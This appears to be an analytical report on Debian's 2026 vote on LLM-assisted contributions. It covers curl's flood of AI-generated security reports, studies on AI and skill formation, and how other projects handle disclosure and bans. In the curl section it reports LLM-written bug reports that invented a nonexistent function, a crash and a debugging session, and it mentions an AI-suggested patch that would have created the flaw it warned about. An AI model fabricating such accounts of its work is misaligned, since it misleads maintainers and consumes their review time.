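A newer account comes from curl, a data-transfer program and library with billions of installations. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which looks for security flaws in open source software, sent the project 45 findings, many with suggested patches. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that some patches were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to analyse the problem and write the fix. One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg and his colleagues noticed the error, but someone who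 knew the code less well might have applied the patch.

### "Human ingenuity"

Russ Allbery thought quality was a poor reason to make rules about LLMs. In early 2026, he wrote that the worst software in Debian's archive was "the product of human ingenuity" (Allbery 2026, *Distributions quote of the week*), and gave the example of procmail, a mail-sorting program notorious for its coding style. He argued that Debian should remove bad software because it is bad. Developers can already look at its bug rate, security record, regressions and user complaints, and he doubted they would learn much more from finding out which tools its authors used.

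Allbery's example shows that having a human author doesn't guarantee quality. It doesn't show that LLM-written packages are as good as handwritten ones on average, and he didn't claim that. His remedy works best for upstream software, which he was discussing, because it usually has a track record. A sponsor who receives a newcomer's first package has no bug reports or complaints to go by, so has to read the package.

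He did worry about the volume of bad code people can produce with agents. In July he seconded choice 7, so he was at least willing to let developers vote on a stricter rule for Debian's own work.

### What happened to curl's maintainers

Curl's security reports show how LLMs can increase a small project's workload. In September 2025 the project was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Each report took between a few hours and several days, and usually needed more than one person.

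Many reports at that time were LLM-written nonsense. Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one whose author blamed a function that did not exist and made up the crash and the debugging session. Such reports were often long and elaborate, and the maintainers had to check every claim by hand, according to a summary of another talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Curl stopped paying rewards for valid reports at the end of January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless ones, LWN reported.

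The reports then improved, but the maintainers' workload grew. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem. By October, the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI and most of them accurate, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Period | Reports to curl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | Most did not identify a security problem |
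| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication |
| November 2026, Anthropic's scan only | 45 at once | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 other bugs, 3 non-bugs, 1 completely wrong |

Ten reports a day is about twenty times the rate of September 2025, though that pace lasted only for some days. Even at two hours each, they would take 20 hours of work a day.

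Better reports take maintainers more time. A maintainer can reject a report that blames a nonexistent function after one search, but if the report describes a real fault, someone has to reproduce it, decide whether an attacker could exploit it, judge how serious it is and fix it. LLMs are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Many of the faults also arise only from combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, as Stenberg (2026) complained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

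Some critics of AI advised him to ignore the reports. He replied that this would leave curl's users exposed to real vulnerabilities. The curl project also can't keep a minor vulnerability out of CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, because if it refuses to list one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

Stenberg wrote in October that all of curl's key maintainers were overloaded. From 26 October, the project asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. In the 14 November issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) counted more than 50 reports under the new policy and 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. Finding time to develop curl had become a challenge.

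The work does make curl safer, since 41 of Anthropic's 45 findings were real problems. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic among servers, commented on Stenberg's April post that his project was clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old. He expected this to save work later, with fewer urgent releases and fewer arguments about what counts as a vulnerability. If he is right, the overload is partly temporary, though Stenberg did not expect it to ease for at least several months.

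### From curl to Debian

Some of this work reaches Debian whatever its policy is. When curl publishes a vulnerability, Debian's developers must check whether it affects the older version in the stable release and, if so, adapt the fix. In April Stenberg expected to publish nearly 50 curl vulnerabilities during 2026. In an informal poll, developers of the Linux kernel, Python, git and more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend.

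The rules on messages in choices 3 and 7 would have dealt with Stenberg's complaint that LLM-written reports were far too long, often hundreds of lines, and repeated the same explanation several times. He preferred reports that began with a short paragraph in the reporter's own words.

Curl's experience with pull requests is closer to what Debian's sponsors face. In the 24 October issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) reported a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over about a month. He didn't mind people using AI if the changes were good, but the quality varied, and many people pasted in long generated explanations instead of talking to the maintainers. He suspected some did not understand the changes their agents had made. Curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg gave no figures for how many AI-assisted changes the project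 accepted or how long they took to review.

Debian's policy depends on reviewers having enough time, because sponsors and maintainers have to catch whatever contributors miss. Suppose a sponsor can check two packages a week and newcomers start sending six. The sponsor has to work three times as long, check less carefully or leave four packages waiting each week. Pogorelec pointed out that reading, running and arguing about code are the first steps people drop when the volume rises. She thought this was awkward for a resolution "whose entire answer to AI risk is human review".

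Choice 5's clause on mass actions would restrain one person who files 500 bug reports, but not 500 people who file one each. Apart from Anthropic's scan, curl's flood of reports came mostly from many people filing separately. They often ran similar tools and reported the same bugs, so the maintainers also had to deal with duplicates.

Nussbaum suggested using LLMs to reduce reviewers' work. Contributors could have an LLM review their code before submitting it, much as Debian already recommends running lintian, and reviewers could use one too. A programmer commenting on LWN's page with Allbery's message said that by March 2026 he often used AI to review complex code, and that it saved time despite many false alarms. A year earlier, he had thought it didn't work for code review. But curl's maintainers already use AI review bots and are still overloaded. A bot can point out likely mistakes,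 but someone still has to decide whether the change is right and whether the project wants it. Limiting how much one person can submit at a time, as curl does, helps more directly, and a Debian sponsor can do it without a new rule.

### Easy tasks as training

Simon Richter was less worried about bad code than about where Debian would find its next members. In the February discussion of Nussbaum's draft, he argued that the main value of an easy task is what the newcomer learns from doing it. An experienced developer can guide an agent to a good result on the same task, but the agent doesn't learn anything and will never join the project. He was especially critical of one-off contributions, which at best would give Debian a trivial fix without a new contributor, and at worst would leave the newcomer just passing messages between an AI and the maintainer.

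Nussbaum thought Richter was afraid that Debian would run out of easy tasks, and answered that it had plenty of work and few newcomers. He also thought LLMs could make harder tasks more accessible by simplifying old code and improving tests and documentation, and could help newcomers understand an unfamiliar program. Richter replied that he had meant something else. He said Debian had traditionally gained members as people learned from easy tasks and moved on to harder ones, and he expected those who did the easy tasks with AI not to gain the understanding they needed. Sean Whitton called this point about onboarding very interesting.

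Richter also thought LLMs would make newcomers harder to judge. Existing members use simple tasks to find out what an applicant can do, and he expected people to give those tasks to an LLM. He thought the resulting contributions would be larger and take longer to review, but would reveal less about the person who sent them.

Richter compared this with debhelper, a set of tools that does most of the routine work of building a package, so that the main build script can be three lines long. Debian still tests applicants on the lower-level details, which most will rarely need. He acknowledged that this can seem silly, but thought it equally silly to have full members who are helpless with a longer script. He would be similarly uneasy about admitting members who needed AI for everyday tasks.

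Ts'o answered that people could have made the same argument against compilers, which left fewer programmers who knew assembly language. He said that as a student at MIT he had been required to spend a semester building a computer from individual chips. MIT later dropped the requirement, and he had since mentored graduates who had never built one and were no worse as systems programmers.

Ts'o's comparison works only for skills that people no longer need. Programmers can usually trust a compiler without checking the machine code, but packagers can't yet trust an LLM that way, and choice 5 expects contributors to understand what they submit. Newcomers therefore still need to know what a correct package looks like, even if they seldom write one by hand. If agents become as dependable as compilers, his argument will be much stronger.

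Richter concluded that Debian should not accept AI-assisted contributions from newcomers, though he saw that it would need a policy on who was "allowed" to use AI. Ts'o objected that people who feared losing future members were proposing to turn them away, which he called "even more self-defeating". Hertzog also expected a ban to make it harder to attract new contributors. None of the three gave figures. Both sides may be partly right, because a ban could reduce the number of people who start, while permission could reduce the share who go on to harder work.

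Richter feared that accepting AI-assisted work would discourage contributors who couldn't afford AI services. Nussbaum agreed that this could become a problem, but said companies currently offered enough free use for typical volunteer work.

### An experiment on learning with AI

Nussbaum referred Richter to Shen and Tamkin's experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) and noted that Anthropic had paid them. The result is unfavorable to AI coding tools, which Anthropic sells.

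According to Anthropic's summary, the participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with it. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, while the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

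The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738) and statistically significant (p = 0.01). It was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an LLM's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

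| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on the assistant to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

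People who asked the AI only about concepts scored almost as well as those who had no AI, and finished slightly sooner. This supports Nussbaum's view that newcomers could use an LLM to learn, and resembles choice 7's distinction between consulting an LLM and submitting its output. But the groups were tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more interested in learning.

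The paper doesn't show that AI made programmers slower, and it tested them only minutes after a single task. Goedecke noted in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes programmers slower and dumber. Unlike the programmers in the experiment, a newcomer to Debian may work on a package for months and get corrections from a sponsor.

### Later evidence

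Other researchers have asked similar questions using different tasks, so their results aren't direct replications. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of these experiments, and their results vary:

- In trials with 1,222 participants in total, Liu and colleagues found that people who had used AI did worse afterwards without it, by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.
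- Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had used the assistant for explanations gained most.
- Bastani and colleagues gave secondary-school students a mathematics tutor based on GPT-4, an older model. The students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable harm.

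Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether AI is helping or harming learning across the population. The experiments are small, and the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do unaided. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) sounds less encouraging. It cites a review of 58 studies of students using AI in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported that over-reliance led to superficial learning.

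*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also gives some support to Richter's point that LLMs make people harder to judge. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people's performance with AI systematically overestimated how well they did later without it. Without AI, those who had earlier asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of that gap may reflect existing differences in ability.

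The closest comparison with unpaid programmers comes from Codeforces, a website where people practise for programming contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looks for a style of practice that suggests reliance on AI. Users who showed more of this style generally improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests. The paper attributes this exception to those contests selecting people who have acquired real skill, including some who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. The study infers AI use from behaviour and can't prove that AI caused the difference.

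Debian also selects its members, but it would find a supervised contest hard to copy. Richter pointed out that Shen and Tamkin could make sure nobody used AI during their quiz, but Debian would struggle to do this for applicants. A test that banned AI would also look arbitrary if Debian's policy allowed AI-assisted contributions. An advocate could still ask an applicant to explain a package on a video call or at a conference, which would reveal more than written answers.

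None of these studies followed volunteers on a Linux distribution or measured whether newcomers stayed. Debian could compare how many first-time contributors return after a year among those who used LLMs and those who didn't, but it would need to know who had used one, and choice 5 leaves disclosure up to contributors.

The experiments fit Richter's suggestion for newcomers better than a ban for everyone, because they measure what people lose while learning something new, not while using a skill they already have. None of the eight proposals made that distinction. No one in Debian has to sponsor a package, so a sponsor who agrees with Richter can still ask a newcomer to make their first package without an LLM.

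## Whether a ban or a duty to disclose would work

Any rule on LLM use, whether it forbids LLMs or only requires people to disclose them, relies on contributors' word. For example, a sponsor who asks a newcomer to make a package without an LLM has to trust the newcomer's word that they didn't use one. Debian's developers disagreed about how much this weakness matters.

### What the proposals asked contributors to disclose

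Choices 1 and 7 had no disclosure clause, since they would have kept LLM output out of direct contributions altogether. The other six did:

| Choice | Wording | What the clause covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Use "must be disclosed" | Any use of an LLM for Debian work |
| 2 | Contributors "should disclose" it | A significant portion that a tool generated or substantially assisted |
| 4 | Work "should be marked" | AI-assisted work, with the contributor judging doubtful cases |
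| 5 | Encouraged, not required | AI-assisted contributions |
| 6 | Encouraged, not required | Use of generative AI "where appropriate" |
| 8 | "we appreciate the disclosure" | LLM use |

The LLM-made comparison page *Debian General Resolution* lists disclosure as "Required" under choices 2 and 4 as well as choice 3. That makes the "should" in choices 2 and 4 sound stronger than the word usually is. Under RFC 2119, which many technical projects use to define these words, "must" is an absolute requirement, but people may depart from a "should" if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences.

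Fedora's policy, which Brooks (2025) set out for its governing council in *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, uses these definitions. Contributors "MUST" disclose an AI tool if they take a significant part of a contribution from it unchanged, and "SHOULD" disclose other uses where this might be useful. Lucas Nussbaum took parts of his February draft from Fedora's policy. His condition on unchanged output was almost the same, but he wrote "should", evidently because he wanted a softer rule.

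### What reviewers would do with the information

The Linux kernel's developers have argued about disclosure in more detail than Debian's because they tried a rule. From early 2026, they asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to the description of any change that an AI tool had helped with. In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable versions, defended the line as a signal that let him take the AI use into account when reviewing a change. He said it was already useful for many changes in his parts of the kernel.

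If a newcomer disclosed that an agent had written a package, a Debian sponsor could start with the copyright file and the lintian overrides, where automated checks miss the most. Without that disclosure, the sponsor would have to check every package this way or risk missing faults.

Jori Koolstra, another participant in the kernel discussion, thought it was more important for reviewers to know what the LLM had done than that someone had used one. This seems right. Using an LLM to translate a package description creates different risks from using one to write an installation script, but a bare tag looks the same in both cases. Choice 2 let contributors choose the form of disclosure, so they could have met its condition with a sentence of explanation instead of a tag.

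Disclosure also lets people avoid AI-assisted work, as Nussbaum and Tobias Frost both wanted. The Rust Project's rule that nobody has to review LLM-written code is practical only if contributors label that code.

Disclosure would have a third use if a court later ruled against some kind of LLM output, or a particular model turned out to copy proprietary code, because Debian could search for labelled contributions instead of examining everything. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, similarly argues that without tags in the kernel, nobody will readily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a defect. It adds that the US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify the AI-generated parts of a work, so a kernel without labels could become impossible to protect under the GPL. That overstates the risk to the kernel, which contains decades of code from before LLMs, but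 the owner of a newer program might well have trouble proving which parts a person wrote.

Labels help with this kind of cleanup only if they stay with the code. At their 2026 summit, the kernel's maintainers suggested moving the information from the change description to the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches. A reviewer sees the cover letter, but someone who searches the code's history years later may not. In Debian, a note in a package's changelog reaches everyone who downloads the package, unlike a remark in a discussion on Salsa.

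The label also has to contain the right details. The kernel's tag originally named the model and its version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, replaced these with the word "LLM" because he thought the names gave AI companies free advertising and were of little use to reviewers. His change makes sense for reviewing, but someone looking for the output of one faulty model would need the model name and version he removed.

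LLVM's developers explicitly chose between these purposes. They ask contributors to label substantial amounts of tool-generated content. The labels are meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a tool generated. None of Debian's proposals stated which purpose mattered more. Choice 2 came closest by asking contributors to make disclosure "clearly visible to the intended audience", which suggests that Nussbaum was thinking mainly of people reading the work at the time.

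### Where the duty would begin

A contributor can't follow a disclosure rule without knowing which uses count. During the kernel debate, one participant asked how much assistance required the tag and offered a scale of examples. The tag didn't distinguish between the first two people on the scale, one who sends whatever patch an LLM returns and one who has an LLM write the patch but then reviews it carefully.

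Lighter uses are harder to classify. In the LLVM discussion *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a developer asked whether to disclose a search engine's automatic summary that had answered a question about Python. The developer thought requiring disclosure of every use was excessive and preferred Fedora's approach. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a member of the Rust community asked about dictation software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. Some disabled programmers depend on dictation, so a rule that covers it can affect whether they contribute.

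Choice 3 would have run into these cases because it covered any use. A maintainer who read one AI summary while looking up a compiler option would have had to mention it, and people who broke the rules could have faced disciplinary action. Most people would probably have ignored the requirement in trivial cases, making it harder to tell a serious breach from a normal habit. Ian Jackson let moderators decide how to interpret the rules, but explicitly allowed them to make exceptions only to his rule on messages.

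Other projects drew the line in different places:

- **Fedora** exempts routine help with grammar, spelling and clarity.
- **The Rust Project** exempts private use, such as asking an LLM to explain existing code, if nobody else sees the output. It treats code from an editor's autocompletion like any other LLM output, so even a trivial change requires disclosure.
- **GCC** requires a tag on any contribution of LLM-generated content, but exempts research, debugging and bug discovery if the output doesn't become part of the contribution.

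Rust's and GCC's rules depend mainly on whether LLM output reaches other people, which a contributor can usually tell. Fedora's and choice 2's depend on what is "significant", which reasonable people may judge differently. But a rule based on output misses some cases that reviewers would care about, such as a program that a person writes by hand after an LLM has chosen the whole design.

LLM-based review makes it even harder to decide which patches count as LLM-assisted. The Linux kernel's developers use a bot called Sashiko to review patches, and Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that it runs several advanced models on each patch to weed out false findings. Koolstra asked whether people would have to tag this kind of review too. If a contributor rewrites a function because the project's own bot found a mistake in it, an LLM has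 assisted the patch, though the contributor may never have used one directly.

### One commit in ten

The kernel's tag is a useful test of what happens when a large project asks people to disclose. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, pressed for a written policy at the maintainers' summit in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), he promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them. The rules appeared with Linux 7.0. A paragraph proposed in *[PATCH] docs* and later added to the kernel's guide for contributors warns that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

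By October, Levin was proposing to drop the tag. About 10% of the 18,533 commits (recorded changes) in the development of Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed many more people used AI. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it.

The 10% figure isn't a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many commits involved an LLM. It does show how little a missing tag can tell a reviewer. The table assumes that every tag was truthful and tries three possible levels of use:

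| Commits that involved an LLM | Share of those with a tag | Share of untagged commits that involved an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |

If half of all commits involved an LLM, the odds that a person wrote an untagged commit unaided would be only slightly better than even. A tag would still be informative, so Kroah-Hartman could make some use of it, but there is a danger that reviewers would check untagged commits less carefully.

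Jeff Layton (2026) argued in July for removing the tag, saying that not everyone used it, that it advertised proprietary companies and that its purpose was unclear. Kroah-Hartman replied to the first point that the developers should get people to follow the rule. By October he supported removing the tag, although he had found it useful himself. Linuxiac doesn't give his reasons.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page, which introduced the tag, no longer includes it. However, in a separate guide on generated content, the developers still ask contributors to disclose their use of such tools, as someone pointed out in a reply to Layton. In 2025, LWN reported Konstantin Ryabitsev's suggestion to put this information in the cover letter, an idea the maintainers later returned to.

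Debian's developers voted in August, after the July arguments appeared but before the October figures did. Those figures support the voters who doubted that a duty to disclose would produce reliable labels. They are weaker evidence against trying one in Debian, because the kernel's rule was only months old and many contributors had never heard of it. A project can partly fix that lack of awareness by asking contributors when they submit code, since some people who would never think to add a tag will answer a direct question. The Rust Project plans to do this with a form that asks every author whether an LLM generated their code.

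### Telling an LLM's work from a person's

Reviewers can try to detect LLM use that contributors don't disclose. But Vlastimil Babka (2026), a kernel maintainer, thought the disclosure tag was impossible to enforce, because a contributor who leaves it out can deny using an LLM. Pogorelec likewise wrote that a Debian maintainer can't tell whether a person or a model produced a diff.

Another kernel developer disagreed, at least about bad patches, which he found easy to recognise by their overly literary descriptions, useless comments, randomly renamed variables and unnecessary rewriting. He suggested teaching Sashiko to flag such patches, which he expected to be more reliable than asking people to tag their own.

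These signs identify careless use best. A contributor who reviews the output thoroughly will remove the useless comments and restore the variable names, and the patch will then look ordinary. Reviewers may accept this limit because the worst patches are the most likely to show the signs, but they can reject those patches for poor quality. To enforce a ban, Debian would also have to identify the good patches made with an LLM.

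Signs also stop working once people know about them. Jynn Nelson's post on the Rust policy mentioned contributors who wrote "Verification: git diff --check" in their descriptions as if it proved something. The command finds little more than stray spaces and leftover conflict markers, so an author who cites it as a test probably hasn't thought about testing. The first person to reply in the Rust community's discussion joked that Nelson had given away the secret and that reviewers would have to find another sign.

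LLM use is especially hard to detect in packaging, because Debian's tools require specific files and formats, and good packagers follow shared conventions. An update that changes a version number and three dependencies contains almost no style to analyse. Longer work, such as a program or a manual, gives a reviewer or a detector more to analyse.

The more people obey a ban, the less Debian can trust any single accusation based on a detector, even a good one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of LLM-written patches and wrongly flags 5% of handwritten ones, and Debian receives 1,000 patches. If most people obey the ban and only 50 patches come from LLMs, the detector flags 45 of them and about 48 handwritten ones, so more than half of the accusations are false. If there were no ban and 500 patches came from LLMs, the same detector would flag 450 of them and only 25 handwritten ones.

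Some contributors would face more of these false accusations than others. The Rust Project warns that people who write English as a second language, neurodivergent people and those who explain too much are the most likely to face suspicion of writing like an LLM. Debian's contributors come from all over the world and mostly use English for discussion, so many of them are writing in a second language. The Rust policy states that "Style is not evidence", and Nelson asks reviewers who doubt an author's answer to report the matter privately to the moderators instead of accusing anyone.

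Moderators would sometimes have better evidence than style. A contributor may admit to using an LLM, paste part of a chatbot's reply by accident, or fail to explain code they sent an hour earlier. Some coding agents also add their names to commit messages unless the user turns this off. Such evidence could justify disciplinary action under choice 3, but it would mostly catch people who were careless or didn't know the rule.

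### The cost of being honest

A duty to disclose works best when contributors lose little by being honest. Under GCC's policy, a patch will be declined if its contributor admits that an LLM wrote fifty lines of the compiler, but it may be accepted if the contributor doesn't mention it. At Rust, an honest author has to find a willing reviewer beforehand and write tests, even when they are hard to write. Both projects have reasons for these rules, but each rule gives dishonest contributors an advantage over honest ones.

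Nussbaum wrote in February that Debian members who admitted using AI came under attack, so even without a rule, most members who used it kept quiet. A duty to disclose could have made this worse by identifying AI users to their attackers. It could also have made disclosure seem routine, since a person attracts less attention when hundreds of colleagues disclose too. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how moderators treat the attacks.

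The same Rust Project policy forbids harassing a contributor for using an LLM, even if the policy bans that use. None of Debian's eight proposals had a comparable rule, though Debian's Code of Conduct already requires respect.

Choice 5 also makes disclosure easier, by holding AI-assisted work to the same standards as any other. Contributors who disclose don't have to write extra tests. But they have nothing to fear from staying silent, so those who expect hostility probably will. The labels Debian gets are likely to be truthful, since nobody has much reason to add a false one, but they will be a poor guide to how many people use LLMs.

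### Whether a ban has to be enforceable

In choice 4, Pierre-Elliott Bécue argued against a ban partly on the grounds that it was "unenforceable". Kees Cook, a kernel developer, had made the same argument a year earlier, calling a ban on LLMs "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Russ Allbery, who had raised a similar doubt about upstream code in 2024, seconded Bécue's text. He also seconded choice 7, so he evidently thought at least some restrictions could be on the ballot even if violations were hard to detect.

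In choice 1, Matthias Geiger conceded that enforcement "could be a challenge", but called the ban a statement of intent that the community could be trusted to follow in good faith.

Debian relies on good faith in similar matters. A sponsor can't usually tell whether a contributor copied a function from an employer's private code, but nobody concludes that Debian should allow it. The rule against copying still influences people who want to do the right thing, and it lets the project act when someone discovers a breach. Geiger's supporters could add that Debian's members are easier to trust than strangers because they have pledged to uphold the Social Contract.

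His answer is weaker for other contributors. People who send one patch to the bug tracker have made no pledge and may never have read Debian's rules. They are also the contributors whose LLM use worries reviewers most. The kernel's developers found that many people didn't know about a tag in their official guide, and just as many might have missed a clause in the Social Contract.

Relying on good faith also works less well when people reject the reason for a rule. Almost everyone in Debian agrees that copying proprietary code is wrong, but many don't think using an LLM is, and most voters ranked choice 1 below having no resolution. Some of them would have obeyed the ban out of respect for the vote, but others might have persuaded themselves that letting an LLM complete a line or suggest a fix didn't count.

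The Rust Project offers a more developed defence of rules that nobody can fully enforce. It says in its policy that many of the clauses are unenforceable and that the aim is to "remove plausible deniability". Once there is a rule, people who send unlabelled LLM output can no longer say they didn't know it mattered, because they have to choose between complying and deliberately breaking the rule. Moderators can then judge what the person did before they consider why. Nelson wanted the rules published because Rust's moderators had previously worked from unpublished ones, so newcomers had their work rejected for reasons they couldn't have known.

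Laurent Pinchart made a shorter version of this argument when the kernel's developers discussed dropping the tag. He argued that some people will always cheat, but the community should still formally state what it expects, according to *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), a report on the Russian technology news site OpenNET. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, replied that this had nothing to do with expectations. He rejected rules of the form "don't use AI for X" and sarcastically proposed forbidding compilers so that developers could prove they understood assembly code.

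Torvalds's reply is about whether the choice of tool should matter, not whether a rule about it can work. Someone who shares his view has no reason to want a ban even if detection were perfect. Pinchart's argument supports a written rule only if the project has already agreed on what it expects. The kernel's leading maintainers had not agreed with Pinchart, and Debian's developers were split, so a close vote for a ban would have recorded only the winning side's expectations.

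A ban would also have discouraged disclosure. Where LLM use is allowed, a contributor can mention it and ask the reviewer to check a doubtful passage. Under choice 1, mentioning it would have meant admitting to breaking the ban, so people who broke it would have hidden information the reviewer needs. This may be what Bécue had in mind when he called a ban "counter-productive". How much this matters depends on how many people would have stopped using LLMs, and nobody has measured that for any project with a ban.

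### How six projects handle LLM-written work

Gentoo's ban is the oldest of the policies compared here and one of the shortest. Górny (2024) announced that the Gentoo Council had approved it unanimously on 14 April 2024. The policy forbids any content created "with the assistance of" natural-language AI tools, but lets the council reconsider if a tool appears that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. It includes no penalty or method of detection.

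| Project | LLM-written contributions | Disclosure | If someone breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Forbidden | No separate rule | No procedure in the text |
| GCC | Small changes, and test cases of any size | A tag on all LLM-generated content | Maintainers guide the contributor |
| Rust | Trivial changes, and code that a reviewer has agreed to look at | Required for nearly all output that others see | A warning, then possibly a ban, for lying; otherwise reviewers and moderators decide |
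| Fedora | Allowed | Required for significant unchanged output | Private report to the Fedora Council |
| LLVM | Allowed after human review, except for beginners' tasks | A label on substantial amounts | A standard reply, then a warning label, then moderators |
| Linux kernel | Allowed after human review | Requested, without a standard tag | No specific penalty |

GCC's size limit comes from copyright law. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) gives the threshold for a "legally significant" change as roughly 15 lines of code or text. Many packaging updates are shorter than that, so a Debian rule modelled closely on GCC's would have exempted much everyday maintenance, but Choice 7 didn't include the threshold.

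LLVM's rules resemble what Simon Richter wanted for Debian. LLVM marks some easy issues as "good first issues" and forbids anyone to use AI tools to solve them, because they are meant as learning exercises. Maintainers can't detect violations any better than elsewhere, but the rule is easy to understand and places little burden on experienced developers. Debian's bug tracker has a "newcomer" tag that could serve the same purpose.

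LLVM's procedure for breaches also avoids arguments about who wrote what. Like GDAL's, it starts with a standard request to explain why the work is worth reviewing. The contributor can respond by making the patch smaller or more useful, and never has to prove that a person wrote it. If the contributor doesn't improve the patch, the maintainer can call in moderators, who may lock the discussion.

Several projects forbid uses that Debian's proposals didn't mention. Fedora doesn't let anyone use AI as the sole or final judge of a contribution, or to assess a person's standing in the community. Rust doesn't let an LLM's review replace a human one. Under Debian's choice 5, a sponsor who let an LLM approve a newcomer's package would break no explicit rule about sponsoring, though uploading generated material without human review would go against the choice's text.

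### What Debian's drafters borrowed

Geiger named Gentoo's policy as a source for choice 1. Both texts "expressly" forbid contributions made with an LLM's assistance, and neither sets a penalty. He left out Gentoo's clause about reconsidering the ban for a better tool. That clause would have answered part of Wouter Verhelst's complaint that choice 1 ignored future LLMs.

Besides disclosure, Nussbaum drew on Fedora's policy for the requirement that contributors vouch for their submissions. Fedora's contributors vouch for "quality, license compliance, and utility", while choice 2 lists technical merit, security, licence compliance and utility. In February, Nussbaum had also listed LLVM's policy as an example of what other projects were doing. LLVM's developers had copied some of its text from Fedora's proposal, so two of his examples were related. Marc Haber took parts of choice 5 from Nussbaum's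 draft but left out Fedora's disclosure requirement.

Gard Spreemann modelled choice 7 on the policies of GCC and Rust, which were both very new. GCC's steering committee announced its policy on 29 July, after Debian's discussion period had begun, and Nelson explained Rust's on 5 August, ten days before voting opened. Spreemann could use their reasoning but had no results to show that such rules worked.

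Bécue named no source for his rule on signatures in choice 4, but the Linux kernel and GCC projects have similar rules, which forbid AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line.

Rust's policy may yield better evidence than the kernel's tag did. Rust reviewers put an "ai-assisted" label on LLM-written changes, which lets the project track their authors over time. The results will cover only authors who disclose, which is one reason the policy reserves its explicit penalty for lying. Debian could treat lying the same way without making disclosure compulsory. Choice 5 lets contributors leave LLM use unmentioned, but nothing in it allows them to lie when a reviewer asks directly.

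## What followed the vote

Voting closed at the end of 28 August, and the count began three minutes later, according to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026). Kurt Roeckx, the Project Secretary, then announced that choice 5 had won. One developer resigned the same morning. Marc Haber and Lucas Nussbaum, whose proposals had finished first and second, both said they had regrets.

### Haber and Nussbaum on the result

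Slashdot reported that Haber was sorry Debian would lose contributors, though he thought this would have happened whichever side won. He considered it too early for a final decision and suggested returning to the subject "in two years or so" (around August 2028). He also called the resolution a mess that should serve as a warning. Under his text, developers can change Debian's position through discussion alone, without another vote.

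Nussbaum, a former Project Leader, had seconded choice 5 but regretted that it didn't acknowledge all the legitimate concerns about AI. *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* quotes the concerns he listed: the environment, uncertainty over copyright and licensing, the health of free software communities, and aggressive scraping. The complaint is fair except on copyright, which choice 5 discusses.

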